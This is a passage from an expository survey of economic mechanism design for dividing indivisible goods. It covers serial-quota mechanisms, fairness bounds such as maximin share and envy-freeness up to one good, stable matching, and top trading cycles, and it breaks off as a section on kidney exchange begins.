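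Pápai (2001) also allowed agents to dislike some goods. The only truthful and non-bossy rules that can produce every allocation are then *sequential dictatorships*, in which agents pick whole bundles in turn and the first agent's choice may determine who picks next. Quota rules are excluded because an agent with a quota of two could never get three goods. Ehlers and Klaus (2003) required truthfulness and efficiency and also obtained dictatorships.

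Two later results fix how many goods the mechanism assigns. Hatfield (2009) assumed responsive preferences and gave everyone the same number of goods. Hosseini and Larson assumed lexicographic preferences and compared an allocation only with others that assign the same total number of goods. The table lists the conditions that each theorem adds to truthfulness and non-bossiness.

| Theorem | Preferences over bundles | Further conditions | Mechanisms that remain |
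|---|---|---|---|
| Pápai (2000) | Strict, a larger number always better | Efficiency, neutrality | Serial-quota |
| Pápai (2000) | Strict, an extra good never hurts | Efficiency, neutrality | Serial-quota, with quotas of at most one after the first agent |
| Pápai (2001) | All strict rankings | Every allocation possible | Sequential dictatorships |
| Hatfield (2009) | Responsive, equal bundle sizes | Efficiency | Sequential dictatorships with equal quotas; with neutrality, serial-quota |
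| Hosseini and Larson | Lexicographic | Efficiency for a fixed number of goods, neutrality | Serial-quota |
| Babaioff and Manaker Morag | Any strict class closed under renaming that contains the lexicographic preferences | Neutrality | Serial-quota |

### A characterization without efficiency

The result in the last row does not require efficiency. Babaioff and Manaker Morag consider any class of strict rankings of bundles in which an extra good never hurts. The class must contain every lexicographic preference and, for each ranking in it, every ranking obtained by permuting the names of the goods. On every such class, a deterministic mechanism is truthful, non-bossy and neutral if and only if it is a serial-quota mechanism. This holds even when mechanisms may leave goods unassigned.

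The theorem covers lexicographic preferences, additive preferences without ties, strict responsive preferences, and all strict preferences in which more goods are better. It does not cover Pápai's first class, because a lexicographic agent prefers her favourite good to any two others.

None of the three conditions is redundant. A mechanism that gives each agent her worst bundle of a fixed size is neutral and non-bossy but not truthful. One that lets the first agent's preferences decide what everyone gets is truthful and neutral but bossy. A mechanism that always chooses the same allocation is truthful and non-bossy but not neutral.

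The characterization is the same when agents report utilities. If no agent is indifferent between two bundles, the imitation argument and non-bossiness imply that the allocation depends only on the rankings of bundles, so we can apply the theorem for rankings. If values are additive, the mechanism needs only a ranking of single goods from each agent.

### From lexicographic preferences to the rest

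If a mechanism for additive values is truthful, non-bossy and neutral, it keeps these properties when restricted to lexicographic preferences. A theorem for lexicographic preferences would therefore determine what the mechanism does at those profiles. But the mechanism might follow a different rule when Ann's values are 5, 4 and 3, which are not lexicographic because the two lesser objects are together worth more than the best one. Babaioff and Manaker Morag first prove the lexicographic case and then show that the mechanism must follow the same rule at all other additive profiles.

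Both parts use a monotonicity property. Suppose Ann changes her report so that every bundle she ranked below her current one stays below it. A truthful mechanism must still give her the same bundle, and non-bossiness then implies that everyone else's bundle also stays the same.

In the lexicographic case, we start by deriving efficiency from the other conditions. We first assume that the mechanism hands out every good. Suppose Ann holds x and Ben holds y, and both would gain by swapping them. By monotonicity, we can move the other goods they hold to the top of their lists, and everyone else's own goods to the top of theirs, without changing the allocation. Ann then ranks y directly above x, and Ben ranks x directly above y.

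Suppose we exchange the names of x and y. Ann now ranks x above y, Ben ranks y above x, and by neutrality Ann holds y and Ben holds x. If Ann moves y back above x and Ben moves x back above y, each only raises a good they already hold, so the allocation stays the same. Restoring the other agents' original lists doesn't change it either, because this affects only how they rank goods they do not hold. All the reports are now the same as before the renaming, but Ann held x then and holds y now, which is a contradiction.

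The same argument rules out longer cycles of trades. With lexicographic preferences, ruling out all such cycles is enough for efficiency, because anyone who gains from a reallocation gets a good that she prefers to everything she gives up. The previous holder of that good must also have gained, so we can repeat the step with her and continue until we find a cycle.

An argument adapted from Hatfield then shows that if all agents have the same lexicographic ranking, each gets a block of consecutive goods. With six goods and two agents, one agent might get the best good and the other the remaining five. By neutrality, the sizes and order of the blocks do not depend on the common ranking, so they determine the quotas and the picking order. Monotonicity extends the result to agents with different lexicographic rankings.

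### The control lemma

To go beyond lexicographic preferences, Babaioff and Manaker Morag adapt a lemma from an earlier study of two agents, *Truthful Allocation Mechanisms Without Payments* by Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2018). In that study, an agent with additive values *strongly desires* a set of goods if each good in the set is worth more to her than all the goods outside it combined. She *controls* the set if she gets all of it whenever she strongly desires it. The *control lemma* states that if everyone strongly desires a set at some profile and one agent gets all of it, then she controls it.

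The proof is short with two agents. Suppose Ann gets the whole set S in one case where she and Ben both strongly desire it. If Ben could get any good in S by changing his report, he would gain, which strategyproofness rules out. Ann therefore keeps S whatever Ben reports. She also keeps S if her values change but she still strongly desires it, because if she lost any of S by reporting her new values, she would do better to report the old ones. Ann therefore gets S whenever she strongly desires it.

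With three or more agents, the first step fails because a change in Ben's report might move goods between Ann and Cleo. Babaioff and Manaker Morag replace that step with a comparison to lexicographic profiles, where they already know what the mechanism does.

The lemma lets us determine what the first agent gets under any preferences in the class. Suppose Ann picks first at lexicographic profiles and her quota is two. She then controls every pair of goods. She also gets exactly two goods at every other profile, because we can replace each agent's preferences with a lexicographic ranking that puts the goods they hold at the top. By monotonicity the allocation does not change, and the quotas apply to it.

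If Ann's favourite pair is {a, b} but the mechanism gives her another pair, she can get both a and b by claiming to want them above everything else. This works even if a and b are a pair of gloves, each of little use alone. A truthful mechanism must therefore give her the pair she likes best. We can then remove Ann and her goods and apply the same reasoning to the remaining agents.

The last step covers mechanisms that leave some goods unallocated. Babaioff and Manaker Morag add a dummy agent who receives the leftover goods and whose report has no effect. The enlarged mechanism allocates every good and is still truthful, non-bossy and neutral, so it is a serial-quota mechanism. The dummy must pick last, because if she picked earlier, her report could change her bundle. Removing her leaves a serial-quota mechanism for the original agents. This step needs a theorem that holds for any number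 of agents, because adding the dummy turns a two-agent problem into a three-agent one.

### Ties between bundles

The theorem assumes that agents are never indifferent between different bundles. If ties are possible, a mechanism that satisfies the three conditions at profiles without ties is still a serial-quota mechanism at those profiles, but Babaioff and Manaker Morag leave open how it can allocate goods at profiles with ties. One difficulty is that an agent may not want her full quota. If her quota is three and she values only one of the remaining goods, she is equally happy taking that good alone or with one or two others, but her choice affects what is left for other agents.

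Neutrality also becomes too demanding when people can be indifferent between goods. Suppose Ann and Ben are each indifferent between two goods. Swapping the goods' names leaves both reports unchanged, so the allocation must stay the same. But neutrality also requires the two goods to change places in the allocation, which is possible only if one person gets both or nobody gets either. *Who Picks First?* (Chernulich and Yenmez, 2026) therefore uses rules that may select several allocations when there are ties.

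Ties do not rescue a mechanism from an impossibility that already applies without them, because impossibilities carry over to larger domains.

### Two agents without neutrality

Neutrality excludes many truthful mechanisms. For example, a family may want a rule that treats an heirloom with a natural claimant differently from the other goods. Amanatidis and colleagues characterize all truthful mechanisms that divide every good between two agents with additive values, whether or not the mechanisms are neutral. Non-bossiness holds automatically in this setting, because one agent's bundle determines the other's.

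Every such mechanism is a *picking-exchange mechanism*. Suppose Ann and Ben divide seven heirlooms, labelled a to g. Ann chooses one of the bundles {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}, and Ben gets whatever remains of a, b, c and d. Ann also starts with e and f, and Ben starts with g. They exchange {e, f} for {g} if the exchange makes both better off.

| | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
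| Ann's values | 3 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben's values | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Ann values her three offers at 8, 9 and 10, so she takes the best one, d, and Ben gets a, b and c. The exchange raises Ann's value from 5 to 7 and Ben's from 4 to 7, so it goes ahead. Ann cannot gain by lying in the first part because she chooses from a fixed menu, and neither agent can gain by lying in the second because each can only accept or block a fixed exchange.

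In general, each agent may have a menu of this kind, and there may be several possible exchanges. No two exchanges can involve the same good. Otherwise the agents might disagree about which exchange was better, and each could try to block the other's favourite by misreporting.

Ann's choice from the menu depends on more than her ranking of single goods. If d were worth 8.5 to her instead of 10, it would still be her favourite good, but she would choose {b, c}. This mechanism is not neutral, so the serial-quota theorem excludes it. When Amanatidis and colleagues add neutrality and rule out ties, the only mechanisms left are those in which one agent picks a fixed number of goods and the other gets the rest. This agrees with Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem.

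The set of non-neutral mechanisms is much richer with three or more agents. Amanatidis and colleagues describe a family in which the goods one agent leaves on her menu determine how the others divide those goods, but this family does not contain every truthful and non-bossy mechanism. Babaioff and Manaker Morag think a full characterization is out of reach for now.

### The fairest mechanisms for two agents

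The control lemma limits how fair a truthful mechanism can be. If both agents want one good more than all the others combined, one of them gets it and therefore controls it. Suppose there are six goods and Ann controls a. Ann values a at 6, Ben values it at 1,000, and both value each other good at 1. Ann must get a, so Ben has at most 5 and envies her by at least 995. If Ben got a and Ann got everything else, Ben would feel no envy and Ann would envy him by only 1. Raising Ben's value for a increases his envy in the first allocation without limit, while Ann's envy in the second stays at 1, so truthful mechanisms cannot even approximately minimise envy.

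Exact envy-freeness is often impossible for indivisible goods, so researchers use weaker conditions. An allocation is *envy-free up to one good* if each agent likes her own bundle at least as much as any other agent's bundle with some single good removed. It is *envy-free up to any good* if this is true whichever good we remove. An agent's *maximin share* is the most she can guarantee herself if she divides the goods into as many bundles as there are agents and gets the worst one.

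These conditions allow an agent to control one good but not two. Suppose Ann controls {a, b}, and both agents value these two goods far above the rest. Ann takes both, so Ben gets neither, although his maximin share is about the value of one of them. Amanatidis and colleagues show that with three or more goods, the mechanisms without this defect divide the goods into at most two groups. Ann picks one good from the first group and Ben gets the rest of it. Ben picks one good from the second group and Ann gets the rest.

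The only information such mechanisms need is which good each agent likes best in a group. With m goods, the best of them guarantee each agent 1/⌊m/2⌋ of her maximin share, where ⌊m/2⌋ is m/2 rounded down. No truthful mechanism that allocates every good can guarantee more. Apart from how they break ties, all truthful mechanisms with a nontrivial guarantee of this kind are therefore ordinal. The menu of {a, b}, {b, c} and {d} uses Ann's values, but it also gives her control of pairs, so Ben may get almost nothing. Truthful mechanisms can use intensities here, but this does not improve worst-case fairness.

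Envy-freeness up to one good is possible with four goods but not with five or more. With four goods, Ann can pick one good from {a, b} and Ben one from {c, d}, and each also gets the good the other leaves.

### The same mechanism under different preferences

Suppose two agents with lexicographic preferences share six goods by a serial-quota mechanism with quotas of 1 and 5. The first agent takes her favourite good and does not envy the second. The second agent may envy her, but her bundle contains only one good, so his envy disappears if that good is removed. The allocation is therefore envy-free up to any good. Both agents also get at least their maximin share, which is the worse bundle in their own best division of the goods. For each agent, that division separates the favourite good from the other five, and the worse bundle is the other five. The first agent prefers her favourite good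 to the other five. The second agent gets five goods, which are at worst his five least favourite.

Now suppose both agents have additive values and value all six goods equally. The first agent's maximin share is three goods, because she could divide the six into two groups of three, but she gets only one good, a third of that share. She also envies the second agent even after we remove one of his five goods. The conclusion is almost the same if we make the values slightly unequal to avoid ties.

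Quotas of 3 and 3 give the opposite results. They are fair when values are equal. If the agents are lexicographic and rank the goods in the same order, the first takes the three best goods, and the second still envies her after we remove any one of them. The table shows whether each procedure always produces an allocation that is envy-free up to one good. It also includes alternating picks, which are not truthful.

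| Procedure for six goods | Truthful | Lexicographic preferences | Nearly equal additive values | All additive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas of 1 and 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Quotas of 3 and 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Alternating picks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The same mechanisms are truthful, non-bossy and neutral for every class of preferences that Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem covers, but whether those mechanisms are fair depends on the class. Hosseini, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations under Lexicographic Preferences*, prove that for lexicographic agents, an allocation satisfies fairness up to any good exactly when every agent whom someone envies has only one good. If Ben envies Ann, her bundle contains a good that he prefers to everything in his own, so if she also had a second good, he would still envy her after it was removed.

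Hosseini and colleagues then show how to find every allocation that is both efficient and envy-free up to any good. The agents pick one good each in some order, and then those whom nobody envies take turns picking the remaining goods. The last agent to pick in the first round is always among them. If the mechanism must also be truthful, non-bossy and neutral, that agent gets all the remaining goods. With additive values, efficiency and envy-freeness up to any good can conflict even when truthfulness is not required, at least if agents may value some goods at zero.

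Hosseini and colleagues give the example of an inheritance of a house, a car and some appliances. An heir might well prefer any bundle with the house to any bundle without it. With season tickets or places on courses, people seem more likely to value the objects almost equally, and quotas of 1 and 5 would then be hard to defend.

### How fair serial-quota mechanisms can be

For additive values in general, the best quotas give one good to every agent except the last, who gets the rest. With n agents and m goods, where m is at least n + 2, this guarantees everyone the fraction

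1/⌊(m − n + 2)/2⌋

of her maximin share. By Babaioff and Manaker Morag's characterization, no truthful, non-bossy and neutral mechanism can guarantee more.

To derive the formula, suppose each agent divides the goods into n bundles so as to make the worst one as good as possible. The others take n − 1 goods before the last agent, so at least one of her bundles is intact and she gets her full maximin share. Any earlier agent picks after at most n − 2 goods are gone, so at least two of her bundles are intact. In the worst case, exactly two are intact and each of the other n − 2 has lost at least one good, so the two intact bundles contain at most m − n + 2 goods between them, and the smaller one contains at most half of these. None of these goods is worth more to her than the one she picks, which gives the bound.

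Other quotas do worse. An agent with a quota of zero gets nothing. If every quota is positive and an agent before the last can take two goods, those ahead of the last agent take at least n goods in total. These may be the only n goods that the last agent values much, and then she gets almost nothing, although her maximin share is worth one of them.

With ten agents and 100 goods, the guarantee is 1/46 of each agent's maximin share. Algorithms that assume honest reports can guarantee every agent more than three quarters of her maximin share. These limits apply to deterministic mechanisms, whereas giving all the goods to a randomly drawn agent is truthful and gives everyone a fair share on average.

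Envy-freeness up to one good is even harder to achieve. Babaioff and Manaker Morag show that a truthful, non-bossy and neutral mechanism for additive values can satisfy it only if it allocates at most n + 1 goods to n agents when there are no ties. If anyone but the last agent had two goods, the last agent might value those two and almost nothing else, and would still envy the holder after one was removed. If the last agent had three goods and all goods were nearly equal in value, agents with one good would envy her even after one of hers was removed. Every agent must therefore have a quota of one, except the last, who may have two. With five agents and 1,000 goods, at least 994 goods would remain unallocated.

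With additive values, efficiency conflicts with a good maximin guarantee. An efficient serial-quota mechanism can give a quota above one only to the first agent, but a good guarantee requires giving the large quota to the last agent. Lexicographic preferences remove this conflict, because any serial-quota mechanism whose quotas use up all the goods is then efficient.

### When the organiser sees only rankings of single objects

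An organiser who asks people to rank single objects cannot tell whether their values are nearly equal or close to lexicographic. Chernulich and Yenmez therefore compare bundles by *pairwise dominance*, a condition from Aziz and colleagues. One bundle dominates another if we can pair each object in the second with a different object in the first that is at least as good.

They define strategyproofness and weak strategyproofness the same way as for lotteries, but with pairwise dominance in place of stochastic dominance. Envy-freeness up to one good must also hold for every additive utility that fits the ranking.

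Chernulich and Yenmez study *drafts*, in which agents pick one object at a time in a fixed sequence. They prove that a rule is a draft if and only if it hands out every object, is neutral, and keeps the allocation the same when each agent's assigned objects only move up in her ranking. We can find the sequence from any profile in which all agents have the same ranking, since whoever gets the kth-best object has the kth pick. By neutrality, the sequence is the same for every common ranking.

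For agents with different rankings, we run the draft with this sequence and list the objects in the order in which the agents pick them. If every agent had this list as her ranking, the rule would give them the same bundles as the draft does. We then replace the common list with the agents' true rankings. Each agent preferred the object she picked to everything left, so every object below it on the common list is also below it in her own ranking. Her objects have only moved up, so the allocation stays the same.

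This theorem does not cover incentives, and most drafts are manipulable. Whenever someone else picks between two of an agent's turns, the agent may do better by taking a contested object first and leaving her favourite for later, as Ann did when she and Ben alternated over four objects. The bundle she gets by lying can dominate the one she would get by being truthful, so the draft is not even weakly strategyproof. If each agent makes all her picks in a row, the draft is a serial-quota mechanism and is strategyproof. Chernulich and Yenmez conclude that serial-quota mechanisms are the only rules that allocate every object and are neutral, strategyproof and non-bossy.

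This also follows from Babaioff and Manaker Morag's theorem, because such a rule stays truthful, non-bossy and neutral if agents report additive values and the rule uses only the rankings those values imply. Their theorem is broader because it also rules out mechanisms that use agents' preferences over whole bundles.

Drafts have some advantages for organisers who are willing to accept manipulation. If an agent's utility is additive, reporting her ranking truthfully maximises both her worst-case and her best-case utility over the others' possible reports. She can gain by lying only if she has some idea of what the others will report. Students in Harvard Business School's course draft evidently did, since Budish and Cantillon (2012) found that they manipulated substantially and that this materially reduced welfare.

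A draft never produces an allocation that another allocation dominates for everyone on the basis of rankings alone, but both agents may still want to trade because of their cardinal values. Suppose they pick in the order Ann, Ben, Ben, Ann and both rank the objects a, b, c, d. Ann gets {a, d} and Ben gets {b, c}. If Ann's values are 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 and Ben's are 100, 3, 2 and 1, swapping bundles raises Ann's total from 4.5 to 5 and Ben's from 5 to 101. With quotas of two each, Ann would pick both her objects first, so she would get her favourite pair and refuse any exchange of equal size.

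### Fairness against weak truthfulness

A draft is envy-free up to one good in this strong sense only if it proceeds in rounds, with everyone making a first pick before anyone makes a second, and so on. Chernulich and Yenmez find that, because rounds separate an agent's turns, no draft is both envy-free up to one good and weakly strategyproof if at least two agents get more than one object.

For two agents who get at least two objects each, they extend the conflict from drafts to every neutral rule that allocates all the objects. Their result holds for four or more objects, while the impossibility of Amanatidis and colleagues requires at least five but does not assume neutrality. With four objects, neutrality is essential, as shown by the rule that lets Ann pick from {a, b} and Ben from {c, d}.

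Although this impossibility uses the weak version of truthfulness, we cannot extend it to mechanisms that collect utilities by choosing one utility function for each ranking, because that conversion does not preserve the fairness condition. A cardinal mechanism needs to be fair only for the values that agents report, while the theorem requires fairness for every additive utility that fits the ranking. If the organiser knows that all four objects have nearly equal values, quotas of two objects per agent are strategyproof, neutral and envy-free up to one good.

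With three agents, the conflict can disappear if some of them get only one object. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo share five objects, and Cleo gets her favourite. Her next two objects form one pool and her last two form another. Ann picks first from the first pool, Ben picks first from the second, and each gets what the other leaves. Cleo has no reason to lie because telling the truth gets her her favourite object. Ann and Ben have no reason to lie either, because they cannot affect the pools. Each of them picks first from one pool, so any envy between them disappears once we remove one object. The rule is neutral because the pools depend on Cleo's ranking and not on the names of the objects. It is bossy because Cleo can change what Ann and Ben get without changing her own object. Chernulich and Yenmez leave open whether any such rule exists for three or more agents when everyone gets at least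 two objects.

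## Two-sided matching, exchange of owned objects, and yes-or-no preferences

In the allocation problems so far, the objects had no preferences and nobody owned them beforehand. But hospitals care which trainees they get, and people who swap flats can refuse a swap that leaves them worse off. Theorems about such markets therefore usually require an outcome that participants will not refuse or undo.

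### One partner each

Suppose three trainees apply to three hospitals with one post each. A matching is *stable* if no trainee and hospital prefer each other to their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance, the procedure Boston adopted for its schools, always finds a stable matching. Either the trainees or the hospitals make the proposals, and everyone on the proposing side likes the result at least as much as any other stable matching.

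Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no stable mechanism is strategyproof for both sides. His example, with trainees and hospitals in place of men and women, has these rankings:

| Trainee | Ranking | Hospital | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | y, x, z | x | Ann, Cleo, Ben |
| Ben | x, y, z | y | Cleo, Ann, Ben |
| Cleo | x, y, z | z | Ann, Ben, Cleo |

Ben must go to z in any stable matching. If he were at x, Cleo and x would prefer each other to their assigned partners, and if he were at y, the same would be true of Ann and y. The two remaining matchings are both stable. Ann and Cleo prefer the one with Ann at y and Cleo at x, while x and y prefer the one with Ann at x and Cleo at y.

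If the mechanism chooses the first matching, x can gain by moving Ben above Cleo on its list. Ben and x then appear to prefer each other to their partners, so only the second matching is stable, and x gets Ann instead of Cleo. If the mechanism chooses the second matching, Ann can gain by listing z above x. Since z prefers her to Ben, only the first matching is then stable, and she gets y instead of x.

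Roth's theorem also holds if participants report utilities. Stability depends only on who prefers whom, so either lie still leaves only one stable matching. The theorem also holds if the mechanism draws lots between the two matchings. Unless the first matching is certain, Ann can lie to make sure of y, and unless the second is certain, x can lie to make sure of Ann. In either case, the liar's new outcome stochastically dominates the truthful one, so a stable mechanism cannot even be weakly SD-strategyproof.

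Roth showed that in deferred acceptance, truth-telling is best for everyone on the proposing side, and nobody on the other side can gain by misstating their first choice. He suggested letting individuals propose to institutions, because institutions that rank applicants by grades or exam scores cannot lie about their rankings as easily without being noticed.

If we drop stability, we can also get a mechanism that is both strategyproof and efficient by letting the trainees pick hospitals in a fixed order, but this can force a hospital to take someone it would rather not have. If participants may stay unmatched, we can require *individual rationality*, meaning that nobody ends up worse off than if they hadn't taken part. Sönmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, reports a theorem by Alcalde and Barberà (1994) that no strategyproof mechanism for this market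 is both efficient and individually rational.

### Colleges that admit several students

A college with several places has preferences over groups of students, much as agents earlier had preferences over bundles of objects. *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem* (Roth 1985) assumes that these preferences are responsive. Earlier authors, including Roth, had treated a college with two places as two colleges with one place each. This works for finding stable matchings but leads to wrong conclusions about incentives.

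In Roth's example, college x has two places, and y and z have one each.

| College | Ranking | Student | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (two places) | Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Ann | z, x, y |
| y | Ann, Ben, Cleo, Dan | Ben | y, x, z |
| z | Cleo, Ann, Ben, Dan | Cleo | x, z, y |
| | | Dan | x, y, z |

The only stable matching gives every student their first choice, so x gets Cleo and Dan. Suppose x claims that only Ben and Dan are acceptable. Then x rejects Cleo, who applies to z, and z drops Ann for her. Ann applies to x, is rejected, and applies to y, which drops Ben for her. Ben then goes to x. College x ends up with Ben and Dan, and this is again the only stable matching. Since a stable mechanism must produce the only stable matching in each case, no stable mechanism is strategyproof for colleges, even one in which the colleges make the proposals.

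If the two places at x belonged to separate colleges, neither college could bring this about alone. If only the college that would have admitted Cleo refused her, she would take the place at the other college and push out Dan. The other college must therefore refuse her too, although it gains nothing and still ends up with Dan. The theorem for colleges with one place each does not exclude this kind of help, because it only rules out joint lies from which every liar gains. A college that has both places can refuse Cleo for both without another college's help.

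Additive values do not change the result. The lie replaces Cleo with Ben and leaves Dan in place, so the college gains under every additive utility that fits its ranking, and also under lexicographic preferences. Roth notes that asking colleges to rank whole groups would make no difference, and the same is true of asking for utilities. With responsive preferences, stability depends only on the rankings of individuals, so the same matching would still be the only stable one.

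Students can still safely be truthful if they make the proposals, because each of them wants only one place.

### Stable lotteries from rankings

Schools and employers often rank applicants in broad categories, and organisers break the ties by lot. Even if every matching that might be drawn is stable, some participants may want to change the lottery beforehand. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (Imamura and Kawase, 2026) gives an example with three workers and three firms. One stable matching gives every worker their first choice, and another gives every firm its first choice. If a coin toss decides between them, one of the workers gets either her first or third choice, and one of the firms gets either its first or third choice. This worker and firm rank each other second, so both would gain by shifting some probability from their third choices to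 each other.

A random matching is *ex-ante stable* if no worker and firm can gain in this way and nobody would rather give up some of their probability of being matched. When everyone has at most one partner, we can check this from rankings alone, because moving probability from one partner to another benefits someone exactly when they rank the new partner higher. Ex-ante efficiency still depends on how strong preferences are, as it does when allocating objects.

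It is less clear that rankings are enough when institutions choose groups, because the probability of being matched with each partner no longer determines an institution's expected utility. Imamura and Kawase consider a school that has two places and wants a mix of student types. Students a and b are of one type and c is of another. The school could toss a coin to choose between {a, c} and {b}, or between {a, b} and {c}. Each student gets in with probability 1/2 either way, but the school prefers the first coin toss because its two-student group is mixed.

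Imamura and Kawase's main assumption is that partners are substitutes, which they define by comparing any two groups an agent could have. Any member of only the first group can be moved to the second, perhaps in exchange for one of its members, without lowering the total value of the two groups. They also require fairness, which means, for example, that an applicant who wants a larger chance at a firm must not have a smaller one than somebody the firm ranks equally. They prove that stable and fair random allocations always exist under this assumption. They also prove that a ranking of groups is enough to find them all, since any two valuations of this kind with the same ranking lead to the same set.

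An organiser may still need utilities to choose the lottery that carries out such an allocation. Suppose a firm has two posts and each of four workers should get one with probability 1/2. The organiser can split the workers into two pairs, in any of three ways, and toss a coin to decide which pair gets the posts. Imamura and Kawase construct three valuations that rank groups identically, but each valuation makes a different one of these lotteries worse than the other two, so no lottery is best under all three.

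This problem disappears with additive values, because each coin toss gives the firm half the total value of the four workers. Rankings of individual partners are then enough to find the stable and fair allocations and to carry them out, even if institutions face limits such as a maximum number of students of each type.

These results concern the information an organiser needs, which participants may still have reason to misreport. In one-to-one matching, every ex-ante stable allocation is a lottery over stable matchings, and Roth's first example shows that any mechanism choosing such lotteries is manipulable.

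### Exchanging one object each

Now suppose the objects have no preferences, but each person starts with one and wants to exchange it. The standard mechanism is *top trading cycles*, which Shapley and Scarf published in 1974 and attributed to David Gale. Everyone points to the owner of their favourite remaining object, possibly themselves. At least one cycle forms, because there are finitely many people and each points to someone. Everyone in a cycle takes the object they point to and leaves, and the others repeat the procedure.

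Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo own offices a, b and c. Ann ranks them b, c, a, Ben ranks them c, a, b, and Cleo ranks them a, b, c. Ann points to Ben, Ben to Cleo and Cleo to Ann, so all three get their favourites.

The mechanism is individually rational because a person's own object stays available until she leaves. It is also strategyproof. When Ann leaves, she takes her favorite remaining object, so she could do better only with an object that left earlier. Those objects left in cycles that did not include her, and the same cycles would have formed whatever she reported.

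Ma (1994), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Strict Core in a Market with Indivisibilities*, proved that no mechanism other than top trading cycles is strategyproof, efficient and individually rational. The theorem assumes strict rankings, but it also covers deterministic mechanisms that collect utilities. Suppose such a mechanism departed from top trading cycles at some profile of utilities. We could use those utilities to represent the agents' rankings at that profile, and choose any utilities consistent with each of the remaining rankings. The conversion described earlier would then produce an ordinal mechanism that meets Ma's conditions but is not top trading cycles, which contradicts the theorem. This argument does not require non-bossiness, which we needed to rule out the use of intensities when nobody owned anything.

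A condition on pairs can also replace the efficiency condition. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, show that top trading cycles is the only strategyproof and individually rational mechanism under which no two people could swap their original objects so that one is better off and neither is worse off. They point out that deferred acceptance is similarly the only mechanism that is individually rational, leaves no pair who would rather match with each other, and is strategyproof for the side that proposes.

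### Owners of several objects

Sönmez proved that no rule is strategyproof, efficient and individually rational if even one person owns several objects and people may have any strict ranking of bundles. His proof uses the *core*, the set of allocations that no group can improve on by trading only what its members own.

Suppose an allocation is in the core, and each person reports a ranking that puts her original bundle directly after the one she would get. Then that allocation is the only efficient and individually rational outcome. If people switch back to their true rankings one at a time, strategyproofness and the other two conditions keep the outcome the same at each step, so the mechanism must choose this allocation at the true rankings. If the core contains two allocations that people value differently, the mechanism would have to choose both. With one object each, the core always contains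 exactly one allocation, the one that top trading cycles finds. When someone owns several objects, it can contain more.

This argument does not apply directly to additive or lexicographic preferences. Suppose Ann owns c and would get {a, b, c}. If she always prefers having more objects, every ranking she could report places {a, c} between {a, b, c} and {c}, so she cannot rank {c} directly after {a, b, c}.

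Todo, Sun and Yokoo (2014) proved in *Strategyproof Exchange with Multiple Private Endowments* that strategyproofness and efficiency conflict even under lexicographic preferences. In their model, people can also hide objects they own, so strategyproofness implies individual rationality, because anyone can hide all their objects and keep them. If we require individual rationality separately, the conflict holds even when people can't hide objects.

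Suppose Ann owns a and b and ranks the objects c, a, b, while Ben owns c and ranks them a, b, c. Both have responsive preferences.

1. If Ben reports the ranking a, c, b, he appears unwilling to accept b alone for c. Keeping the original objects is inefficient, because both would gain by exchanging a for c. Every other efficient exchange that both would accept gives Ben a.
2. Ben must therefore also get a when he is truthful, since otherwise he would gain from that lie. This leaves Ann with c and at most b.
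3. If Ann reports the ranking a, c, b, she appears unwilling to give up a. The only efficient exchange that both would accept is b for c, and she ends up with {a, c}. She prefers this to what she gets by being truthful, so the mechanism is not strategyproof.

The proof uses only responsiveness, so it applies to lexicographic preferences, to additive values in general, and to additive values that are nearly equal.

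A version of top trading cycles that lets people trade several objects is not strategyproof, but it satisfies a weaker form of truthfulness. In the example, it exchanges a for c and leaves Ann with {b, c}. Ann gains by moving her own object a to the top of her list, but not by moving one object to the bottom. Coreno and Feng (2024), in *Some Characterizations of TTC in Multiple-Object Reallocation Problems*, show that for lexicographic preferences, this is the only efficient mechanism that prevents people from gaining by moving one object to the bottom, gives everyone as many objects as they brought, and meets a weak participation condition.

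The difference between additive and lexicographic preferences matters more if objects come in types. In *On the Shapley-Scarf Economy*, Konishi, Quint and Wako (2001) studied markets in which, for example, everyone owns one house and one car and must end up with one of each. Even with additive values, the core may be empty, and the strict core may contain several allocations.

Suppose Ann and Ben would each gain 3 by exchanging houses. Exchanging cars would gain Ann 1 but cost Ben 1.

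| Exchange | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Houses only | 3 | 3 |
| Cars only | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

If Ben claims that losing his car would lower his utility by 4, the only efficient exchange that both would accept is to swap just the houses. When he is truthful, a strategyproof mechanism must therefore also swap just the houses. But if Ann claims that she would lose 1 by swapping houses and gain 3 by swapping cars, she appears unwilling to swap just the houses. The mechanism must then swap both, which has a true value of 4 to her.

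These numbers are only differences in value between two houses or two cars, so the example works even if every house is worth more than every car. *Exchange of Indivisible Objects with Asymmetry* (2015) proves a general result of this kind for additive values, but finds that a mechanism with all three properties exists for some lexicographic preferences.

The conflict disappears if everyone is known to care about houses first and about cars only when the houses are the same. Running top trading cycles separately for houses and for cars then works. Nobody would accept a worse house for a better car, so both the reallocation and each person's incentives separate into two markets. Neither of the lies above is possible, since each requires reporting that a difference in cars outweighs one in houses. If some people might care about cars first, both lies and the conflict become possible again.

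| What people own | Preferences | Strategyproof, efficient and individually rational mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| One object each | Any strict ranking | Only top trading cycles |
| Several objects, no types | Additive or lexicographic | None in general |
| One house and one car each | Additive | None in general |
| One house and one car each | Lexicographic, order of types unknown | None in general |
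| One house and one car each | Lexicographic, houses first for everyone | Separate top trading cycles |

### Yes-or-no preferences

Limits on the length of trading cycles also cause a conflict. A patient who needs a kidney may have a willing but incompatible donor, and two such patients may be able to exchange donors. Hospitals may be unable to organise exchanges among more than two patient-donor pairs.

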